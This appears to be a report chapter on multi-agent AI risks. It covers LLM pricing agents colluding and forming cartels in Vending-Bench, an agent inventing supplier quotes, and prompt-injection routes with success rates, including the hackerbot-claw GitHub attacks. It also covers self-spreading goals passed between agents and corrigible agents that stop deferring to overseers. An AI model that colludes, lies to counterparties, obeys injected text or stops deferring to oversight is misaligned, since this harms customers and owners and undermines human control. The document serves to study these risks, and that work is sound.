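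The German petrol stations are the main evidence from a real market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, point out that margins there rose only when all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. If better demand prediction had caused the rise, a station should have gained from the software even when its competitors didn't use it. This suggests that the programs were affecting each other. But the economists had to infer from changes in pricing which stations used the software, so they may have misclassified some.

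### Language models and price wars

Language models need no special training to set prices. Fish and colleagues put two agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the simulated market that Calvano's group had used. The two products differ slightly, so a lower price attracts some of the rival's customers but not all of them. Apart from a scaling factor, the demand for product 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

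where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 stands for customers who buy neither. Each unit costs 1 to supply. With these numbers, the competitive price is about 1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge about 1.92.

Each run lasted 300 rounds. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits and their competitor's prices for the last 100 rounds, along with notes they had written to themselves. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest collusion, explain the demand formula or mention that the competitor was a machine.

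The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and a small change in their instructions strongly affected how high prices went. In half of the 42 runs, the instructions warned against actions that undermine profitability. In the other half, they mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. The first version led to higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly. When asked, agents given that version also said that lower prices increase sales, so the second version had shifted their focus without giving them new information.

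Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of a price war was one of the causes. They returned to an early point in a run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had without the new note. Yet only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans used the term "price war", and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A company that searched its agent's notes for signs of collusion might therefore find very little.

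Prices also stayed high in later tests with GPT-5.2 and with two firms that used different kinds of agent. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents sold several products and chose quantities instead of prices. They divided the market between them.

Anthropic ran a pricing game with larger groups of three to eight Claude agents, all paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When they could not communicate directly, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

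Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if competition had pushed them all down to cost. Telling the two apart requires knowing how high the price was. Anthropic describes the result as collusion but does not publish the prices, so it's unclear how much customers would have overpaid. All the agents were copies of one company's models.

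One run by Bichler and colleagues shows how matching a competitor's price can push prices up. A language-model agent competed with a simple program that raised its price by one step after each round with a sale and lowered it by one step after each round without one. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price, and they split the customers. The program counted its share as a sale and raised its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21 and stayed there, and unlike the two booksellers on Amazon, they kept their customers.

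### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

The agents in these experiments mostly came from one developer and could rarely make explicit deals. In a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, models from competing companies can make such deals. It is a version of *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs runs all the agents, so they have different developers but the same owner.

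In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks that each had bought for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the same test, states that Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol to the simulated management. When Opus lowered its price to $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty. Management gave the same noncommittal answer to every message and never intervened, and customers ended up paying one cent less.

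The episode also shows a limit of the stove example, in which the threat of being matched can deter a $1 price cut but not a one-cent one. A one-cent cut would earn the first shop an extra $249 in the first week and then cost it only 50 cents a week, so it would take almost ten years to lose what it had gained. An agent will resist making cuts that small only if it expects a worse response, such as a price war.

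TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but it later proposed minimum prices and ways to split up the products.

Anthropic's models have gone back and forth on collusion:

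- An earlier Claude model agreed with a rival to charge $3 for water, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It also raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when a competitor ran out.
- Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than the models before it, as Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May.
- Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.
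- Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games.
- Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

The goal of making money stayed the same, so it can't explain these changes. They more likely come from differences in how Anthropic trained the models, although the competitors changed too, and neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded in the games with Opus 5.5. A shop could therefore join or leave a cartel by updating its agent to a new model, even if it keeps the same instructions.

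Opus 5.5 also made less money than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone, averaging $9,235 compared with $11,182. Its refusal to join cartels cannot explain that difference, because a model running alone has no competitors to collude with.

These results come from a simulation, and TechRadar reported that the earlier Claude model had indicated it knew this. An agent might be more careful if it thought real customers and regulators were involved, but it might not be if its owner rewarded it for profit and nobody checked its emails.

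### What makes collusion break down

Keppo and colleagues tested how well tacit collusion survives when sellers differ. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The researchers told some agents to maximise long-term profit and others short-term profit, and varied how much each agent could see of its competitors' past prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
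| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
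| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this fits the stove example. An agent that considers only this week's profit will always cut its price, and one that can't see a rival's cut can't respond to it. More sellers also make undercutting more tempting. If five shops share the 100 customers at $15, each earns $100 a week. A shop that cuts to $14 earns $400 in the first week and $80 a week once the others match it, so it takes 15 weeks of lower profits to cancel out the gain, compared with three weeks when there are only two shops.

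The example does not explain why three agents charged more than two, or why a difference in model size had so little effect. In the mixed-size pair, the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues' mixed agents also kept prices high, so shops that buy different models may still not compete. To compete, sellers seem to need differences that stop them from reading or responding to each other's prices.

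Bichler and colleagues also found that the information an agent is given greatly affects the prices it sets. In one of their two main setups, a language model was given the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices above the competitive level. In the other setup, the model was given a summary of its own results and chose, every 25 or 50 rounds, how often to charge each possible price. Two of these agents ended up close to the competitive price.

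To find out why, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with slightly different products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices the most. Each version ran only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. But they mean a regulator could know an agent's instructions and model and still not be able to tell whether it will keep prices high.

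When agents with different set-ups competed, prices didn't always settle at a fixed equilibrium. One agent would set a high price, and its rival would learn to charge a little less. The first agent would then briefly drop its price to win some sales before raising it again. Both prices could stay above cost throughout.

### Could shopping agents lower prices instead?

AI agents could also help customers. Comparing shops takes time, and sellers can charge more when customers stop after two or three. An assistant that checks every shop in seconds would remove most of this *search cost*, and an overpriced shop would lose its customers at once.

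In Bichler and colleagues' main market, every customer already buys from the cheapest seller. The agents with full price histories charged less there than in the market where sellers' products differed slightly, which supports the argument that easy comparison makes it harder to keep prices high. But they still charged more than the competitive price.

Public prices also help sellers watch each other. In the stove example, the rival took a week to match the price cut. If its agent checked prices every day, the first shop would lose its advantage after one day, and three more days at the lower price would cancel its gain. The same price list that helps a customer's assistant find the cheapest stove lets a competitor's agent respond before many customers have benefited.

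Agents can make competition tougher when their opponents are slow or well informed. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, agents that worked from summaries earned 71% to 72% of all profits against four standard algorithms over 2,000 rounds, mainly by charging less. In another run, a standard algorithm with access to the language model's prices kept its own one or two steps lower. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped charging its high price, and both prices fell to about a fifth of the way from cost to the maximum.

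These experiments can't show how much shopping agents would lower prices, because they used a formula instead of real customers. Real assistants might also ask for private discounts, which competitors couldn't see and so couldn't match. Hiding rivals' prices reduced collusion in the experiments, so private bargaining could lower prices. It would also make each customer's price depend on how well their agent bargains.

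### When one side has a better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee got $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without asking the employees for approval. In the version of the experiment where employees exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

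Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of running on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The employees didn't know about this difference while the agents were trading.

Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than Haiku. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given an average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

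Employees with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's at 4.05, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

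Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help much either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, almost all of it because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. A customer with a weaker agent therefore could not expect to make up the difference with tougher instructions.

The people in this experiment had separate interests, which is rare in research on AI agents, but all the agents came from one company. The participants were colleagues trading inexpensive things, and nobody carried out the deals from the mixed markets. People might look more closely at a deal for a car or a flat, but they would still need something to compare it with, and outside an experiment no one can see what a better agent would have achieved.

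Bargaining agents can also gain an advantage by lying. Opus 5.5, which had refused to join cartels, lied to its simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench. It once reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had invented. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. A seller's agent that can't check a rival quote must either risk losing the sale or match a price that may be invented.

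Both sides also have a reason to keep buying better agents. If the two effects in Project Deal add up, moving both sides from Haiku to Opus would raise the price by $2.68 through the seller's upgrade and lower it by $2.45 through the buyer's, a net increase of 23 cents. Each side would be paying for a more expensive model mainly to offset the other side's upgrade.

The same could happen in disputes over hospital bills, if a hospital used AI to write its claims and an insurer used AI to find reasons to reject them. It could also happen in hiring, where an applicant's AI might tailor a letter to an employer's screening software, and the employer might respond with stricter software. Project Deal did not test either situation, and an unequal contest could do more harm in both than in a market for used bikes. A buyer can walk away from an overpriced bike, but a patient can't walk away from an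 operation that has already happened, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

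## How do errors and hostile instructions pass from one system to another?

In one of Andon Labs' simulations, a supplier matched a price quote that Opus 5.5 had invented. The error spread no further, but if the supplier's agent had reported the quote to a price-tracking service, other agents could have bargained with the same false figure, even though their owners had never dealt with Opus.

### Why agents act on what they read

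Agents learn about the world largely by reading text that other people and systems wrote, and their instructions also arrive as text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and other text, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in its input. In his example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system that scores applications to approve the candidate, and the system may follow the instruction. Text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction is called *prompt injection*.

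Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into a web form and the database would run them. Programmers solved it by making the database treat everything from the form as data. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks they may never get an equivalent fix, since they have no separate category for data. Developers can make an attack less likely to work and limit what a fooled agent can do, but some risk remains.

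Honest mistakes, such as a wrong delivery date, also get through because the agent reading them often has little evidence of how careful the source is. Anthropic points out that most applications test models on following instructions, which gives the models little practice at judging who deserves trust.

### What happens to an error in a chain

Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then put each article through a series of rewrites in different styles, such as a humorous version or one for teenagers, and answered the questions after each rewrite. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

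A small, steady loss would be enough to cause this. Suppose each rewrite preserves a fixed share *r* of the answers that have survived so far, regardless of what happened earlier. After *n* rewrites, the score is

0.96 × *r*ⁿ

If each rewrite keeps the same fraction *r* of the score, a fall from 96% to 60% over eight rewrites means *r* is (0.60/0.96)^(1/8), or about 0.943. Each rewrite then loses a little under 6% of the remaining score, which an editor checking only one rewrite might accept. After twenty rewrites, the score would be about 30%.

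GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a funny version of a news story will naturally leave things out, so some of the wrong answers probably reflect missing facts and not false ones. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, ran a stricter test on 19 newer models. They asked for edits that a second edit could undo, such as splitting a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense and then merging them again. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. The table shows how much of the content survived, along with what a fixed rate of loss would predict from the first two edits:

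| Model | Score after 2 edits | Fixed-rate prediction for 20 edits | Actual score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

All five did better than predicted because they lost content fastest at the beginning. Perhaps the fragile parts of a document break first. The test also had to repeat some edits to reach twenty, and a repeated edit may do less new damage. Either way, a short trial is a poor guide to how a system will do over a long chain of edits. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after twenty.

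Each of those chains used one model throughout. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) built chains from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, which come from three different developers. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, so later agents removed more unsupported material than they added. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because the later agents cut some true claims along with the doubtful ones. The later agents had a chance to repair errors because they could see the original question and all the earlier answers, whereas each rewrite of a news article started from the previous version.

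Errors do more damage when several agents repeat them to each other. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an agent as having a separate chance of adopting a false claim from each colleague that mentions it. If each chance is 20%, three mentions give a combined chance of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The three colleagues may all have read the same message, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be.

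*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found this effect in a sequence of four agents that had to choose between people of different ages, sexes and races. Later agents treated the first agent's reasoning as strong confirmation, and the group's bias grew. A group that mixed models was less biased than one single-model group but more biased than the other, so using different models did not solve the problem.

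### Three routes for hostile content

Attackers can use the same paths as ordinary errors. One path is through shared tools and the *registries*, or public directories, where agents find them. Another is through code repositories. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN showed that a repository with no obviously malicious code could lead a coding assistant to run harmful commands on its user's computer. A poisoned tool or repository can reach every agent that uses it, whoever owns the agent.

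Hostile instructions can also spread through messages between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which each compromised agent automatically forwarded the instructions to others. In another experiment, a single doctored image spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If every compromised agent compromises one more in each round, the total doubles every round, and twenty rounds are enough to reach a million agents.

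A message can influence other systems without containing a command. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found that one persuasive agent could shift the beliefs of many others, partly through intermediary agents that summarised or endorsed what it had written. The last agent in such a chain may never have received anything directly from the persuader.

The third path is public signals, such as product reviews, forum comments and bug reports. Anyone can post them, and an attacker does not need to know which agents will read them. Many public sites exist to collect text from strangers, so closing them would defeat their purpose.

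An organisation that has vetted its own agents is still exposed in three ways. Vetting covers an agent's model, instructions and permissions, but strangers write much of what the agent reads. A tool can also change after the check, and a trusted partner's agent can pass on hostile text that has misled it. Signed messages would prove who sent the text, but not whether the sender had been misled.

Developers measure how often prompt injection works. Engineers at Datadog, a company that makes software for monitoring computer systems, quote some of these figures in *When an AI agent came knocking* (by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper):

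| Model | Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 58.4% |

If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about one time in 400 against Opus and one time in 12 against Haiku. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their odds would change as they went on. Even the Opus rate is a concern when there are many targets. Datadog's engineers counted more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's tool for running Claude on GitHub, the code-sharing site. At that rate, an attacker who tried each one once would succeed about 24 times if they all ran Opus 4.6. Workflows on cheaper models would be much easier to fool.

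### The hackerbot-claw attacks

In late February 2026, one party's AI agent apparently attacked another party's AI system in the open world. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reported that a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw had targeted several well-known software projects. The account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude Opus model.

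Hamsen and colleagues give a first-hand account of the attack on Datadog, one of the targets. On 27 February, hackerbot-claw posted two bug reports in one of the company's public repositories. Datadog uses Claude to read such reports and assign them to a team. These two contained instructions meant to take control of Claude, which ignored them both times and kept sorting. Its response to one began, "I can see this is a malicious issue attempting to manipulate me". Datadog had also restricted the workflow, so even if Claude had followed the instructions, it could not have reached sensitive passwords or changed the company's code.

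The attacker had more success that day against an ordinary automated workflow that used no language model, where it ran its own commands and added a harmless change to a separate branch of the code. Other safeguards protected the main version. A second AI system at Datadog, which screens proposed code changes, had issued an alert within a minute of the first attempt.

Other projects did worse. Varun Sharma (2026), whose security firm StepSecurity first reported the campaign, found that the attacker ran its own code at at least four of seven targets. The attacker also stole a key that allowed changes to one of GitHub's most popular repositories. Sharma reports that it also tried to manipulate another project's AI code reviewer into adding malicious code.

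Datadog's records confirm that an outside party attacked its AI system and failed, but not that the attacker was an AI agent acting alone. That claim rests mostly on the attacking account's description of itself. If that description is accurate, the attacker and its target had different owners but ran on models from the same developer. Sharing a developer did not make Claude, the target's model, any more willing to cooperate with the attacker.

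### Two tests of trust

Datadog's assistant had an easy decision in one respect, because it shouldn't take orders from a bug report. Deciding which source to believe is harder when they all provide information rather than instructions. Anthropic tested this in two experiments on its own models.

In one experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scouts, which were scripts rather than AI models, sent it partly overlapping reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could work this out by comparing the reports. If two scouts report that traffic on a road is moving at 60 and a third keeps reporting 20, the third is probably lying.

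Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models were generally better at noticing the contradictions and discounting the scout's reports.

In the other experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all the agents favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew facts that the others didn't. Suppose everyone knows three good things about Ana, and each of the four agents knows a different good thing about Ben. Ben is ahead four to three, but each agent sees Ana ahead three to one. The group will choose correctly only if its members mention their private facts and believe each other's.

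A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. Most groups did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing because their discussions settled on what everyone already knew.

More suspicion would help an agent with the lying scout, because it would ignore the source that disagrees with the majority. In the hiring group, however, the agent who disagrees may hold the decisive fact, and the same habit would lead the others to ignore it. More trust would help the group but make the agent with the scout easier to mislead. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, describes a similar trade-off between security and collaboration in teams where an attacker has compromised one agent.

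A better rule would separate claims that other sources contradict from claims that they can't confirm. Other reports about the same road contradict the scout's, while nobody in the group has evidence against the fact about Ben. Mythos 5 scored about 85% on both tests, so a model can do well on both. But the rule fails against a liar who invents something nobody else can check, as Opus 5.5 did with its supplier. People rely on more than judgement in such cases. Anthropic notes that courts discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness, and that people who lie risk their reputations, though an unfamiliar agent in an open environment often has no reputation to lose.

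### Goals and habits that spread

Agents can also pick up new goals from each other. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied texts that persuade an agent to adopt a goal and pass it on. They had another language model write many versions, kept the ones that spread best and repeated the process.

In one set of tests, researchers infected one agent in each team of six coding agents with a goal. A love of whales spread easily among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, which left their assigned work and began writing software to translate whale sounds. Harmful goals spread less easily. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Goals rarely reached the rest of the team when the infected agent could communicate with it only through one intermediary.

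The researchers then arranged agents in long chains. After each pair exchanged messages, the agents lost their memory of the conversation and kept only their files. Many goals changed as they passed along the chain. A text about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the Linux computers the agents ran on, and it spread just as well. Texts with instructions to copy them exactly changed less. Some of these led agents to take a harmful action, such as deleting a user's files, by presenting it as helpful. More capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect with these texts as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune.

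If an infected agent passes such a text on with probability *p* at each meeting, the number of infected agents will tend to grow when each meets more than 1/*p* others. Infected agents passed the text on 55% of the time if they had copied it into the file that holds their standing instructions, and 17% of the time if they had saved it elsewhere. The thresholds are therefore about two meetings in the first case and six in the second.

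A short warning in agents' instructions about ideas that try to spread themselves stopped almost all infections. The warning still worked when the researchers developed new texts to get past it, and warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the text. In an open environment, each owner decides whether to add the warning. If each agent meets ten others and passes a text on 55% of the time, an infected agent infects 5.5 others on average. More than 82% of agents would then need the warning to bring that number below one, assuming that agents meet at random and the warning always works.

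Papadopoulos and colleagues had less success on their own copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Persuasive posts alone did not start an outbreak, because agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. A hybrid attack that also used conventional malware spread moderately well among copies of Gemini 3 Flash. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation cites the study as finding that the risk is currently easy to mitigate. He adds that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread among real agents. He also mentions OpenAI agents that justified continuing a cyberattack on the grounds that their peers were doing it.

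Agents may pick up habits from each other even without instructions to do so. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that ordinary agents acquired antisocial traits after playing competitive games. The effect was stronger when their opponents had instructions to be malicious. Warning agents about self-spreading ideas might not prevent this, because they have received no such idea to reject.

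In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested a route that is even harder to block. A number with no apparent connection to lions makes some models more likely to name the lion as their favourite animal. The researchers told one agent to favour such a number and let it start a conversation that passed through a chain of six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. They discarded the few runs in which the animal's name came up.

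The last agent still named the lion about three times as often as a model that had taken part in no conversation. Part of this increase came from discussing any numbers, since random numbers also had an effect. The linked numbers roughly doubled the rate on average compared with random ones. The effect faded along the chain, and at the sixth agent it was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

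The effect on honesty was much smaller. Weckbecker and colleagues chose some numbers that made the model more accurate on questions about common misconceptions and others that made it less accurate, then sent them through a chain of three agents. The third agent's average accuracy was 74.2% with the numbers chosen to raise accuracy and 73.8% with those chosen to lower it. Both were below the model's usual 78.7%, so talking about numbers at all reduced accuracy more than the choice of number did.

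These are weak effects in small, old models, but Anderson considers this route much harder to filter or monitor than the persuasive texts. A company can search its agents' messages for talk of AI dominance or hidden commands, whereas a message about a favourite number looks harmless.

Separately built systems have some protection, because the link between a number and an animal is specific to each model. An agent that runs on a different model might start to favor the number without favoring lions any more than before. But it could still mention the number to the next agent, and if that agent ran on the original model, the preference for lions could reappear. The owner of the agent in between would have seen no change in its behavior.

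## Why can a group of safe systems behave unsafely?

Checking every agent in a group separately doesn't establish that the group is safe. A property *composes* if a group is certain to have it whenever all its members do. If P stands for the property and the agents are numbered 1 to n, P composes when

P(1) and P(2) and … and P(n) together imply P(group)

Some properties compose, meaning that a group has them whenever every agent in it does. For example, if every agent sends only messages in English, so does the group. Keeping within a budget doesn't compose, because the three customer service agents each kept to a $40 limit but together exceeded the $100 limit. One such case proves that a property doesn't compose, but it doesn't show how often groups fail in practice.

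A group can also do something harmful through steps that each look harmless. Anderson gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude for a spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split the campaign into innocent-looking tasks and passed these to other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the campaign as a whole. People intended the harm in that case, but game theory also has examples of harm that nobody intends.

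### Two agents with an off switch

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people oversee it, correct it and shut it down. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026), Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that are corrigible individually remain so as a group. Each agent in their model can act without permission, wait for a person to approve or refuse, or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do good has a reason to wait, because the person may prevent a mistake. They call an agent individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as the other two options *when every other agent is switched off*.

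In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. System A's payoff comes first:

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

When system B is off, system A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. B does the same when A is off, and both systems count as corrigible. When both are on, it is an equilibrium for both to wait, and each gets 6. It is also an equilibrium for both to act, and each gets 3, because a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2.

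Which one they reach depends on what they expect. If A thinks B will act with probability p, its average payoffs are:

- Acting: 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p
- Waiting: 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p

Acting is better when p is above 2/3. Two systems that deferred to people in every solo test could therefore both stop deferring if each became suspicious enough of the other. The payoffs are invented, so the example can't be used to estimate how suspicious real systems would be.

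The problem can arise even without rivalry between countries. In the published version of the paper, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one marketing manager can approve or stop both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. Each agent expects its own campaign, run alone, to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. The manager knows the true figures but sometimes makes the wrong choice.

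An agent acting alone would rather ask the manager (expected value 0.49) than launch without asking (0.48). When two agents both ask, the manager might run only the other agent's campaign, and each agent expects that outcome to lose money. The first agent can rule it out by launching, which raises its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41. The second agent then expects 0.10 if it also launches and 0.03 if it asks, so it launches too. This is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes, and both agents expect less from it than the roughly 0.4 they expect if both ask.

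The formulas in the paper suggest that the result doesn't depend on the gap between asking and launching being as small as 0.01. With the uncertainty in this example, an agent alone defers as long as it expects its campaign to earn or lose no more than 0.5. For the pair, the same formulas make both launching an equilibrium once each agent expects to gain 0.3 from its own campaign and lose 0.3 from the other's. Agents well within the limit for deferring alone can therefore still fail together, although waiting may also be an equilibrium.

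Corrigible agents remain corrigible together in one case, when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Each agent's comparison between acting and waiting then doesn't depend on what the others do, so any number of deferring agents will go on deferring. A small departure from additivity is enough to change this. Suppose two campaigns earn 0.15 more together than separately. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would defer if it were alone. Once the other campaign is running, it expects to add 0.55, which is over the limit, so it no longer defers.

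Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure across many other ways of combining two actions, and consider it typical. Their formal results cover agents that choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, under a single overseer. They expect the problem to be worse with several overseers who have different interests. That seems likely, but they haven't modelled it.

### Failing at the same time

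The advertising agents went wrong by responding to each other. Agents can also fail as a group without any interaction, because they are alike.

Suppose a city relies on 100 delivery agents, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is

Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of 100. This comes to about 8 in 100 million. Now suppose that one shared cause, such as a faulty map, is behind every failure and stops all the agents at once. Each agent still fails on 1% of days, but the chance that ten or more fail together is 1 in 100.

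Both cities average one failure a day, so they can't be distinguished by the reliability of a single agent. A short trial would even wrongly make the city with the shared cause look safer, because it has no failures on 99 days in 100, while the city with independent failures has at least one on 63% of days.

Real groups fall in between. If only a tenth of each agent's failures came from the shared cause, the whole fleet would still stop on one day in a thousand. Ten or more agents would then be about 13,000 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were fully independent. Making agents somewhat different helps, but the few causes they still share soon account for almost all the risk of a mass failure.

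Anthropic has found that copies of its own models often behave alike. In one case, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their work. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

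In the most damaging example, the agents had to queue jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

It is uncertain how much of this would remain among agents from different developers. Anthropic expects more variety in the open world, where agents will have different histories and won't all be Claude, but it still expects agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would. It didn't test mixed groups. The answer probably depends on why the agents behaved alike. Picking the same story title seems to require the same model and nearly the same instructions, but flooding a queue requires only that each agent is trying to finish its job and gains by asking more often. That could be true of agents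 from many different developers.

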